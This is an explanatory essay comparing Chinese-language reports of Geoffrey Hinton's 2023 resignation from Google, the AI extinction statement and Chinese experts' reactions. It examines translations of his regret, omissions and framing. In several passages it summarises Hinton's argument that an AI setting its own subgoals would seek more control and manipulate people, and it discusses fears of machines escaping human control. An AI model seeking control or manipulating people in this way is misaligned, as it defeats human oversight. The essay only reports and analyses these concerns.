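# Chinese reporting on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his AI warnings, May and June 2023

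## The interview and the Chinese media that reported it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his research on neural networks. These are programs that learn from data through layers of simple connected units, and his research on them underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. He joined Google in 2013 after it bought a start-up he had founded with two of his students. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had resigned, aged 75, and was warning of the dangers of AI.

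Chinese outlets translated and summarised that news. They had two more occasions to report similar fears over the next six weeks, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction on 30 May and when Hinton spoke to a conference in Beijing on 10 June. Chinese readers learned of the interview second-hand, so any judgement of the Chinese versions has to start from what Hinton told the American newspaper.

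### What Hinton told the New York Times

Cade Metz wrote the article, headlined "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Hinton told Metz that he had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Metz wrote that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work, though Hinton offered what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

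His most immediate worry was fabricated text, images and video, which he expected to flood the internet until ordinary people would "not be able to know what is true anymore". He also worried about jobs, and 9to5Google's *Geoffrey Hinton, a 'Godfather of AI,' has left Google* lists paralegals, personal assistants and translators among the occupations he had in mind. He told Metz that AI "takes away the drudge work" and might take away more than that.

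Competition between companies made all of this harder to manage. Hinton thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until 2022, holding back what might do harm. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, which threatened Google's main business, and Google hurried to release a similar product. Hinton feared that the contest would grow into a global race that only global regulation could stop. He also doubted that regulation would work because, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can tell whether a company or country is building AI in secret. He thought the best hope was for leading scientists to work together on control, and he did not want anyone to scale the systems up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

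Hinton's two remaining worries were about the machines themselves. AI systems pick up unexpected behaviour from the huge amounts of data they learn from, and he thought this became dangerous once people let them both write and run code. He also no longer thought it would be "30 to 50 years or even longer" before machines could become smarter than people.

The interview includes little about how a clever program would come to threaten anyone. Hinton explained this two days later at an MIT Technology Review conference, which Brown reported in some detail in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He argued that someone will eventually give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that a system with this ability will find that more control helps with almost any goal. If it is much smarter than people, it will also be good at manipulating them, so it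 won't need to "pull levers" itself. At worst, he said, humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". A Chinese report from later in May that gives these arguments probably drew on the conference or other interviews from that week, not on Metz.

Metz also mentioned a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 27,000 people signed it, but Hinton did not.

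On the day the article appeared, Hinton objected on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that "Google has acted very responsibly". WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* and other English-language reports promptly carried the correction. He gave MIT Technology Review a fuller account, which described a constraint on any employee and did not accuse Google of wrongdoing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* quotes his explanation that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

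### The Chinese outlets and how foreign news reaches them

State media are the news organisations that the Chinese Communist Party or government runs, such as the news agency Xinhua, the newspaper People's Daily and the broadcaster CCTV. The state newspaper Reference News (Cankao Xiaoxi, 参考消息) mainly publishes Chinese translations of foreign press reports. Xia's *Impact of power relations on news translation in China* treats the newspaper's work as a series of decisions, from selecting articles to choosing words, each influenced by political power.

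China's general newspapers cover all subjects for the broad public, but they are not a private press. Under rules on internet news that took effect in June 2017, only news organisations, the bodies they control and bodies under a news or propaganda department may gather news online, and private capital may not enter that work. DigiChina's *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017) gives the rules in English.

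Much of the Chinese writing on Hinton appeared in technology media, which report on AI and software for specialists and business readers. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, which the English-language China newsletter ChinaTalk compiled about two years later, profiles the main outlets. AI Era (新智元), founded in 2015, mixes repackaged stories from Western technology media with explanations of new research, and does little reporting of its own. Synced (机器之心), also founded in 2015, follows machine-learning research more closely. QbitAI (量子位) is more accessible, and 36Kr (36氪) covers the business side of technology.

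All of these publish on WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China use daily. Anyone can open a public account there and send articles to subscribers. Ministries, newspapers, companies and hobbyists all use the same format, so readers can't tell who published an article just from the fact that it appeared on WeChat.

The original interview was harder to reach because China had blocked the New York Times website in October 2012, after the paper reported on the hidden wealth of Premier Wen Jiabao's family, as Global Voices' *China Bans Media from Quoting Foreign News* (2013) recounts. In April 2013 the media regulator also forbade Chinese outlets to use foreign news products without authorisation, according to Boehler's *New regulations in China ban journalists from quoting foreign media*. The 2017 rules allow licensed sites to reprint news only from approved Chinese organisations.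 As written, they leave little room for a commercial website to translate an American newspaper, but technology media do it constantly. One likely reason is that the rules define news as reporting on politics, the economy, the military, foreign affairs and similar public matters, and a scientist's resignation from a company does not obviously qualify.

Translations of this kind involve cuts, and the reason for a cut is often hard to establish. In 2025 36Kr ran a shortened Chinese version of an article about AI companions that Zilan Qian had written for ChinaTalk. Qian compared the two and found that the translator had dropped the comparison of American and Chinese regulation, the argument that worries about the birth rate lay behind Beijing's policy, and a passage on national security. The translator had also changed "Great Firewall" to "Great Wall". Even Qian could only guess that the translator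 had found some passages too sensitive and the article too long. It is similarly unclear why any given sentence is missing from a Chinese version of the Hinton interview.

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chang and Schäfer, 2020) provides one good measurement of the AI coverage Chinese readers were used to. It studied 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018 and compared WeChat with People's Daily Online. The two looked much alike, although Zeng, Chang and Schäfer had assumed that WeChat writers would challenge the official line. Companies and government bodies dominated both, and coverage focused mostly on economic potential, with little critical debate. The articles predate ChatGPT by years, so they cannot show how WeChat writers behaved in 2023, but they make it less safe to assume that a WeChat account would be bolder than a state newspaper.

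### China in the spring of 2023

Hinton's warning came while Chinese technology companies were racing to release chatbots. Baidu had demonstrated Ernie Bot in March, and SenseTime and Alibaba followed on 10 and 11 April. *The ChatGPT Rush Hastens China's Race in Artificial Intelligence* (Shan and Chua, 2023) found that almost all the major Chinese technology companies had announced something similar. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and the authorities blocked its website. Officials were concerned about both money and content. The state-run Economic Daily wrote of "signs of a valuation bubble" in technology shares, according to *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I* (Gordon, 2023). On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI, translated in full in *Measures for the Management of Generative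 Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). Providers would have to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public, take responsibility for what their systems produced, keep false information out of it, and make sure it reflected "Socialist Core Values". None of the 21 articles deals with a system that people can no longer control. The draft was still open for public comment when the Hinton story broke, since the consultation ran until 10 May, according to Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI* (2023). On 28 April the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, had called for attention to artificial general intelligence and for "remaining on high alert against risks", in the English of Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023). Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial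 Intelligence is Growing* notes that no earlier account of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI. Nobody specified which risks the leaders meant, but a meeting that Xi Jinping chaired on 30 May gave some indication. It called for stronger national security measures and for efforts to safeguard political security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023).

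In May 2023, an editor in Beijing could find a clause in the government's own draft that matched Hinton's fear of false content, but for his fear of machines escaping control there was only the Politburo's unexplained word "risks". This is a reason to expect Chinese reports to emphasise misuse, though the Western press did so too, and a Chinese text may simply have taken the emphasis from Western reports.

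### Five questions for each text

Five questions bring out the differences between one version and another:

1. How does the writer word the regret?
2. Does the report include Hinton's correction about Google?
3. Which danger comes first?
4. Does the writer state loss of control and extinction plainly?
5. Does any Chinese expert speak?

Hinton's regret is the easiest claim to check, because his original wording is so specific. English-language writers had already misreported it. In the headline of *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), Hinton regrets his life's work without qualification, as he does in 9to5Google's summary. A Chinese headline in which he regrets everything may therefore be an accurate translation of an English report that misstated his regret.

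Without the correction, Hinton looks like a whistle-blower who turned on his employer. With Chinese and American companies in a commercial race, a Chinese reader could easily take the news as a scandal about one of the American ones. A report written in the first hours might have missed the tweet, but timing doesn't explain its absence from one written several days later. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) included the correction near the top on 2 May.

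The interview gives some support to almost any ordering of the dangers. A report could open with false content, which Hinton saw as urgent, or with machines outsmarting people, which is the most dramatic part and the one he had most recently changed his mind about. The Agence France-Presse version in South China Morning Post's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google to warn the world* leads with "profound risks to society and humanity" and credits the phrase to Hinton, as DW does. Brown attributes those words to the pause letter, which Hinton had not signed. A Chinese report that repeats the mistake very likely draws on the agency copy and not on the New York Times.

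A fair way to judge whether a report is plain about loss of control is to compare it with its source. Metz wrote of a "threat to humanity" and quoted Hinton on whether people can control the systems, so a translation that keeps both has left nothing out, even if it never uses the word "extinction". Replacing them with general "risks" or "challenges" would weaken the warning. Reports on the statement of 30 May should also mention extinction, since that was the statement's central concern.

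A Chinese expert's comment would show that an editor treated the warning as a question for China too. A quotation from an independent researcher is stronger evidence of debate than one from an executive whose company sells a chatbot, because companies and officials dominated the articles that Zeng and colleagues collected.

### Gaps in the record

Much of what Chinese writers published about Hinton in those weeks is hard to access. WeChat is one of what Ding, summarising a Chinese article in *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, calls the "walled garden" apps of the Chinese web. These apps are cut off from the wider internet, so an ordinary web search misses most of their contents. Posts also disappear when writers delete them or accounts close, and Article 16 of the 2017 rules requires a provider that finds prohibited content to stop transmitting it and remove it. That rule is no reason to assume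 that censors removed any particular post about Hinton.

As a result, the surviving coverage is lopsided. Articles from outlets with their own websites are easier to find than those published only inside the app, and big accounts are reposted more than small ones. A repost may have a new headline or a later date, or lack paragraphs that the second editor cut. A correction missing from a surviving copy may therefore have been in the first version. Similarly, failing to find a Chinese article that discusses extinction would not show that nobody wrote one.

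Some texts are available to English readers only in machine translation, and ChinaTalk rates WeChat's own translation as mediocre. Even skilled human translators differ on the most important wording. Xinhua translates the Politburo's short phrase 重视防范风险 strongly, as "remaining on high alert against risks". Heide translates it as "importance should be attached to risk prevention"; Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, as "prioritizing risk prevention"; and the newspaper reporters Jiang and Feng as "take risk prevention into account". A reader who saw only one of these could conclude that the Politburo was alarmed, or that it had mentioned risk in passing.

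## How Chinese-language reports translated the interview

Only one of the five mainland texts compared here survives as it first appeared in Chinese. It is a page about the resignation in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao of 12 May, with a long article and an interview, *对话曾毅* ("A dialogue with Zeng Yi"), both by the reporter Shen (沈, 2023). An article that the technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) published soon after the news broke survives as an authorized reprint on the Taiwanese site BlockTempo, which converted it to traditional characters and Taiwanese vocabulary. Two posts by 21CTO, a WeChat account for software developers, survive as English summaries, *Why AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton Quit Google and What It Means for AI Safety* and *Geoffrey Hinton Warns*. The fifth text, CGTN's *BizBeat Ep. 645* (2023), is the short description of a video in English from the state broadcaster's international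 channel, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese readers saw.

Web searches found no report of the resignation from Xinhua, the Global Times, 36Kr, Synced or QbitAI, but these and other large outlets, such as The Paper and Caixin, may have published one. Reports from TechNews (2023) in Taiwan and unwire.hk (2023) in Hong Kong are useful comparisons with mainland coverage, since readers in both places could open the New York Times themselves.

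### The sentence about regret

Metz wrote that Hinton regretted his life's work, but limited the regret to "a part of him". Four of the Chinese outlets included a version of this sentence.

| Text | Wording | In English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GeekPark (mainland), in BlockTempo | 對畢生工作感到後悔和恐懼 | feels regret and fear about his life's work |
| 21CTO (mainland), first post | Chinese not preserved | "some regret about his contributions" |
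| TechNews (Taiwan) | 對畢生工作有點遺憾 | is a little regretful about his life's work |
| unwire.hk (Hong Kong) | 後悔投身 AI 行業 | regrets going into the AI industry |

GeekPark used its version as a headline and repeated it in the text, attributing it to the New York Times. This version omits "a part of him" and adds fear. Both changes probably began in English, and GeekPark seems to have faithfully translated a careless headline. At the foot of its article, TechNews lists an English report headlined "'Godfather of AI' quits Google with regrets and fears about his life's work", and GeekPark's Chinese matches that almost word for word. Hinton's regret is also unqualified in the BBC's story, as reprinted in Saudi Gazette's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023).

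TechNews had the same English headline but wrote 有點 ("a little"), restoring the limit on Hinton's regret. However, its word for regret, 遺憾, is weaker. It is closer to "it's a pity", and people use it even about things that were never their fault, whereas 後悔 means remorse about a choice of one's own that one would take back. TechNews is therefore closer to Metz on how much Hinton regrets, but GeekPark is closer on the kind of regret.

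The Hong Kong site unwire.hk changes what Hinton regrets. It puts his regret about "going into the AI industry" in quotation marks, as if he had said it, and a reader would think he regretted a career decision. Hinton did most of his research in universities and joined Google only in 2013, so the phrase describes a small part of what Metz meant by his life's work. Further down, unwire.hk writes that he regrets developing AI, which is a much better translation.

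All three Chinese versions also had trouble translating "the normal excuse" that Hinton offered next. By calling it an excuse, he admitted that it was a weak defence. GeekPark has him comforting himself with "a normal reason" (正常的理由), which makes the argument sound respectable. TechNews says he often comforts himself with an excuse, apparently because the translator took "normal" to mean "usual". Unwire.hk leaves out the phrase and has him say flatly that other people would have researched AI if he hadn't.

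Shen's article has no sentence about Hinton's regret. It compares his feelings with those of Alfred Nobel and Albert Einstein in old age, calls them exactly alike, and describes how Nobel's self-reproach (自责) peaked when armies used his explosives. A Shanghai reader would have thought Hinton felt more guilt than the New York Times conveyed. GeekPark similarly compares Hinton with Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer, citing their regrets about nuclear weapons.

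### Google's part in the story

GeekPark, TechNews and unwire.hk all included the tweet in which Hinton corrected Metz. TechNews printed the full English text but translated only the last two sentences, so the Chinese gives Hinton's motive but omits his complaint about Metz. The summary of 21CTO's first post reduces the tweet to a remark that Hinton "confirmed his exit on Twitter". Shen, writing eleven days after the tweet, left it out, but the omission matters little because Shen hardly discusses Google and doesn't accuse it of anything.

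The GeekPark article includes the correction but frames Google's caution differently from Hinton. Right after the tweet, under a heading that asks who will be next to leave Google, it summarises a feature from the American technology site The Information about the troubles of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The summary takes up about two-fifths of the article and covers power struggles, cost-cutting and a bureaucratic dislike of risk, which had kept Google's image generator Imagen off the market until OpenAI's DALL-E 2 overtook it. Hinton had praised Google for holding back products that might do harm, but GeekPark presents the same caution as a reason Google was losing.

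### From bad actors to killer robots

21CTO's first post opens with "quite scary" chatbots and the "bad actors" who might exploit them. It cites only the New York Times article, but Hinton said "quite scary" to the BBC, so the post combines at least two interviews. It then presents misinformation as his most urgent concern, followed by job losses, programs that write and run their own code, "threatening humanity itself", and his change of mind about how far off smarter-than-human machines are. Metz arranged the dangers in much the same order, so Chinese politics isn't needed to explain the post's emphasis on misuse, and the post still includes the larger threat.

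Two details in the summary are odd. It says AI will eliminate "rote-memory jobs", but Hinton's phrase was "drudge work", which Madhyamam's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to "freely speak" about dangers of the technology* quotes correctly. Metz wrote separately of people who handle "rote tasks", and somebody probably took "rote" to mean learning by heart. The summary also follows a tribute to Hinton from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, with the sentence "He added that any data—images, audio, video—must be assumed potentially deceptive". "He" can only refer to Dean, and it would be surprising for him to say this that week. Dean's statement, as Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) quotes it, is about taking a responsible approach and "innovating boldly", and the version in TechNews agrees.

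21CTO may not be responsible for either error. BestHub, the site that hosts the summary, says it "distilled and summarized" the text from source material. The content was therefore translated from English into Chinese, then condensed and put back into English. If the post ended with its own comment about not trusting images, a summariser could easily have attributed it to the last person named. Without the Chinese text, nobody can tell which step went wrong, so the summary is decent evidence of the topics 21CTO covered but not of its wording.

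GeekPark also kept Metz's order, but its language is stronger than his in places. It translated his "threat to humanity" as a threat to human existence (對人類的存在構成威脅). It also added that Hinton, asked in a March CBS interview whether AI might destroy humanity, had said this was "not impossible" (並非不可能), an answer TechNews also included. So at least one mainland outlet had raised the possibility of human extinction weeks before the extinction statement.

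GeekPark also made the story more geopolitical. It changed the global race Metz described into one between the United States and China, which it said was already under way, and left out Hinton's view that only global regulation could stop the race. It also omitted his plea not to scale up AI systems until people know whether they can control them. Unwire.hk kept that plea but made it about controlling "artificial general intelligence". CGTN mentioned regulation, ending its description with Hinton and other scientists calling for better rules.

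Metz used "killer robots" as a name for fully autonomous weapons, which Hinton feared might become real. GeekPark adds that Hinton had once left the United States because he didn't want defence money, which helps readers understand that people build such weapons for a purpose. CGTN writes that through "continuous training" the "autonomous killer robot" may "come into being", which makes the weapon sound like a by-product of better face recognition. The unwire.hk report says AI may itself develop into a weapon that attacks people on its own initiative. Hinton did fear machines with goals of their own, but neither CGTN nor unwire.hk gives his argument about subgoals.

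That argument reached Chinese readers through the MIT Technology Review event of 3 May. The second 21CTO post, which is devoted to the event, summarizes the argument but keeps its main steps. It also includes Hinton's opinion that rivalry between countries makes stopping AI development impossible, and one of his reasons for leaving Google, that at 75 his technical abilities had declined. Brown also reports that Hinton left partly because of his age.

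Shen quotes from the same event, and the page has an editor's note with the question of whether humanity will become a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. 21CTO also uses "silicon-based", but Hinton said only "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Both also call the event "semi-public". Most likely one text drew on the other, or both drew on a third one in Chinese, so they are not two independent readings of what Hinton said.

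### Chinese experts and the objections

Wenhui Bao is the only one of these outlets that asked Chinese experts for their views. Its headline says that Hinton is warning people of an urgent risk. Shen's opening paragraph goes further than Hinton did, describing public worry over whether AI is *already* out of control. Shen then writes that Hinton told the New York Times that AI may be a more urgent threat than climate change. Shen probably has the source wrong, since the comparison made headlines a week after the Times interview, when Daniel (2023) reported it in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*.

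Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, had signed the March pause letter. Shen asked him what he made of Hinton's warning. In his printed answer, Zeng doesn't mention Hinton but firmly defends the pause. He said that companies were all building large models and few talked about how to prevent harm, and that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He said a six-month pause would be better than nothing but too short to think the risks through. He too thought the challenge might be more urgent than climate change.

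Zeng and Hinton both saw an urgent risk, but for quite different reasons. Hinton was alarmed because he had come to believe that machines might soon be smarter than people. Zeng told Shen that current AI only looks intelligent and understands nothing, and that the danger lies in people giving it responsibilities that a tool cannot bear.

Liang Zheng, deputy dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, was more relaxed. He began with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it exists, and that by the time they can see them, acting is often too late or too expensive. He argued that people had escaped this dilemma many times. Cars had brakes before they sold in large numbers, and engineers were still adding airbags a century later. He saw no need to worry too much this time either, and cited China's April draft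 rules as a quick response that put a "halter" on the technology, though he conceded that AI was moving very fast. The car comparison works for harms that people can observe and then repair, but it is much less useful for a system that might resist repair, which was Hinton's concern. Liang does not address that concern in anything Shen quotes.

The third expert, Zhang Weiqiang, heads AI governance research at RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua. Zhang said that a model talking nonsense has a technical defect and no self-awareness, and that the technology isn't so frightening if people can identify its output. RealAI sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, which gives Zhang an obvious reason to say so. Zhang also said that even a model's developers cannot predict exactly what it will produce, which is closer to Hinton's worry about unexpected behaviour than Zhang's other remarks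 are.

Shen's own interpretation of the pause letter is the clearest softening in any of these texts. The article repeats the letter's questions about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace people and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It then concludes that the signatories are not worried about AI surpassing human intelligence, but fear it will dissolve the meaning of human life and the ties between people. This conclusion contradicts the questions the article has just repeated. The article then moves on to phishing emails, cloned voices and students who cheat, and ends with Liang's hope that AI will always remain a tool.

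In other reports, the disagreement with Hinton came from abroad. Unwire.hk reports that many experts, including some of Hinton's students and colleagues, thought he was worrying like the man of Qi (杞人憂天), who in an old story feared that the sky would fall. Metz had written only that they called the threat hypothetical. Unwire.hk then gives Hinton's reply that the threat will one day become real if companies continue without regulation. GeekPark wrongly reports that Hinton himself called his fears hypothetical for now. English-language newspapers also carried doubts, including those in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story of 3 May.

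### What Hinton told a Chinese interviewer in 2025

In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview from late 2025, Jany Hejuan Zhao, who chairs the Chinese technology and business outlet TMTPost, asked Hinton whether he regretted his role in pushing humanity towards danger. Hinton distinguished guilty regret, which comes from doing something one knew at the time was wrong, from the regret of hindsight. He said he would make the same choices again with the knowledge he had then, and so did not "feel that guilty."

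Hinton's answer two and a half years later can't prove what he meant in the New York Times. But according to 21CTO's second post, he took much the same position on 3 May 2023, saying that he did not regret his early research and that nobody had foreseen the present crisis. TechNews's mild 遺憾 fits that position better than Shen's comparison with Nobel.

Hinton also told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving Google anyway, but had timed his departure so that he could talk freely to the New York Times. He said his main purpose had been to warn that superintelligent AI might take control, because people seemed to understand that risk least, although he considered misuse more urgent. TechNews had reported in 2023 that he had already cut his hours at Google to 20 per cent, which hinted that he was planning to leave.

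Discussing his responsibility, Hinton told Zhao that the press is nearly always wrong to credit a scientific advance to one person. He thought that progress might have been delayed by decades without Newton or Einstein, but that AI would have arrived a week or two later without him.

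## Chinese coverage of the extinction statement

Four weeks after the interview, Hinton signed a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." His name is first on the signature list, followed by Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award with him, and the heads of three AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

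### The Chinese signatories

Three of the early signatories worked at Chinese institutions. Zhang Ya-Qin had retired from Baidu about three years before and was dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Zhan Xianyuan was an assistant professor at Tsinghua. Zeng Yi, whom Wenhui Bao had interviewed earlier in May, worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The list stayed open after publication, so some of the names on it today may have been added later. All three men are in the copy that Loosley (2023), in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, sent to an Australian mailing list on 31 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, mentions "AI professors from Chinese universities". Zhang and Zhan fit that description, so they had probably signed before publication. Zeng's academy is not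 a university, so it is certain only that he had signed by 31 May.

Two more people with posts in China probably signed later: Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC. They appear between Zhan and the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan in the current version of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but in Loosley's copy Dragan comes directly after Zhan.

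### Who led the reports, and the word for extinction

Searches of the open web found no report of the statement from Xinhua, The Paper, Science and Technology Daily, 36Kr, Synced or QbitAI. This is weak evidence that they ignored it, because Chinese outlets publish a lot only inside WeChat. Three reports from smaller or more specialised outlets are available for comparison.

The earliest report is a brief from the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher, which cited the New York Times on the day of publication. It survives in English as *OpenAI CEO and 350 other AI industry professionals sign an open letter* (2023), which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reposted. On 31 May TechNode, which covers Chinese technology for English readers, published *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). On 3 June Fortune China, the Chinese edition of the American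 business magazine, published a translation of an article by Bove (2023) with the English original beneath it.

| Report | Signatories named first | Word for the danger | Pandemics and nuclear war | Chinese signatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChainCatcher | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | "extinction" | kept | not named |
| TechNode | heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | "human extinction" | left out | all three named |
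| Fortune China (Bove) | Altman | 灭绝 ("extinction") | in the English original on the page | not named |

None of these outlets replaced "extinction" with a milder word. The Chinese in Fortune China is blunter than the English in places. Bove wrote of critics who object to talk of "existential risks", a term that usually also covers disasters that people survive but never recover from. The translator wrote 灭绝风险, "extinction risk", using the ordinary word for a species dying out. Bove's "world-ending" became 灭世, "world-destroying", a word suited to fantasy fiction.

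All three reports put company heads before scientists, though the Center for AI Safety had put Hinton and Bengio first both on its list and in its press release. Fortune China ran a photograph of Altman at the top, captioned with his warning of extinction. The Chinese outlets almost certainly took this emphasis from Western ones. ChainCatcher relied on Roose's New York Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), which opens with "a group of industry leaders". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) has the same emphasis in its headline. The English report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023), begins with "industry chiefs and experts" and names Altman first.

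These reports give Hinton little space, so the questions about his regret and his correction hardly arise. TechNode doesn't mention him at all. Fortune China mentions his resignation in one sentence, and the translation changes its meaning. Bove wrote that Hinton had left Google "so that he could more openly discuss" the risks. The Chinese says he had just left Google and could *therefore* (因此) discuss them more openly, which makes his freedom to speak a result of leaving rather than the reason for it. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been about to retire anyway, so the Chinese sentence is arguably more accurate, but the translator probably didn't intend a correction. The same text says a Washington Post interview from May took place "this month", although the page is dated 3 June, so it looks like a close translation with little editing.

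Of the three, only TechNode treated the statement as news about China. Its headline gives the three Chinese researchers as much prominence as the warning, and its short text mentions a 2020 article Zeng co-wrote on cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics. But TechNode's readers follow China in English, and neither ChainCatcher nor Fortune China mentioned that anyone in China had signed.

### Zeng Yi explains his signature

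On 4 June the Global Times, a state newspaper in the People's Daily group, ran an English essay by Zeng, a Chinese signatory, under the headline "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety". His research centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, posted it the next day as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). The newspaper's headline doesn't mention catastrophe and adds regulation, a word that doesn't appear in the centre's version.

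Zeng defended the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, writing that all three dangers are hard to predict, affect all of humanity and can kill on a vast scale. He described two ways AI might threaten human survival. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard people as ants and compete with them for resources. He considered the short-term danger more pressing because, as he had told Wenhui Bao, current AI understands nothing. Such a system could take an action that threatens human survival without knowing what humans are or what death is, and people might not notice in time. It could also worsen hatred and prejudice or control lethal weapons, and people could deliberately misuse it.

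Zeng and Hinton therefore signed the same statement for the different reasons they had given in May. In his interview with Shen, Zeng had also called AI governance a compulsory exam question, no longer an optional one.

Zeng's essay refers repeatedly to "existential risks" and threats to "human survival" but never uses the word "extinction". He did use the word in July, when he briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first formal meeting on AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him on the risk of AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind", in both the short and long term. The word's absence from his essay in the Global Times, a state newspaper, may therefore not reflect caution. Readers of the essay still learned that a Chinese government adviser thought AI might kill everyone.

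### Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua and in Tianjin

On 8 June, two days before Hinton's talk in Beijing, Zhang Ya-Qin hosted a public discussion at Tsinghua with two other signatories, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the March pause letter. Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, first proposed the one-sentence statement, according to CNN (2023). Four days after the discussion, Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published an account in English, *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023).

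The institute reported that all three speakers had signed, but described the statement as "emphasizing the importance of not overlooking potential risks while focusing on technological advancements". This summary left out that the statement was about extinction and listed AI alongside nuclear war. Although it came from a signatory's own institution, it is the clearest softening of the statement in any of these texts.

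The rest of the account is much franker. It lists three main problems:

- Researchers do not understand why AI systems work as well as they do, which makes it hard to manage the risk of a "runaway" system.
- AI may therefore behave in ways nobody expects. The speakers thought this acceptable in a chatbot that answers questions, but catastrophic in a system that controls nuclear weapons, biotechnology or military operations.
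- Safety research is falling behind, because the companies that control development want to maximise profit.

Tegmark and Krueger warned that humanity might otherwise be making "the gravest mistake in human history". Tegmark proposed using AI to make AI easier to understand, for instance by having systems supply mathematical proofs that they are safe. Krueger wanted countries to slow the "AI arms race", which he did not regard as a zero-sum game. The remarks that the institute attributes to Zhang alone are more general. He recommended that AI be "Responsive, Resilient, and Responsible", and that researchers place ethics above technology. The page makes clear that experts feared losing control of AI, but gives little indication of what Zhang himself thought the worst outcome might be.

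Zhang spoke again on 27 June at the Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in China, held that year in Tianjin. His panel was titled "Generative AI: Friend or Foe". The transcript in Tsinghua AIR's *2023 Summer Davos* (2023) is overwhelmingly about opportunity. Zhang called ChatGPT the first software to pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine can be mistaken for a person in conversation, and compared GPT to an operating system on which every industry would build. He said almost a hundred Chinese companies had started work on generative AI in about six months. He also described his institute's research, such as simulating rare road accidents to train self-driving cars.

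He discussed risk only at the end. He said his colleagues were putting large models into phones and robots, and that this "poses significant risks" because connecting the world of information to the physical and biological worlds would create many safety problems. He mentioned neither extinction nor the statement he had signed four weeks earlier. But the moderator had asked him about the Chinese industry and his own research, not about risk, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind or felt unable to speak. In October he helped convene a meeting of scientists in England, and he and Zeng both signed its declaration. The Chinese text that Tsinghua AIR published warns that uncontrolled AI development could bring intolerable risks to all of humanity (为全人类带来不可容忍的风险).

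### The objections and the replies

Many Western critics disliked the statement. On the day it appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology rather than the technology itself. They also thought "global priority" should be reserved for the most important and urgent problems. Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* pointed to harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data.

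Others suspected the companies' motives. Warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, which helps sales, and large companies can afford to comply with strict regulation more easily than smaller rivals can.

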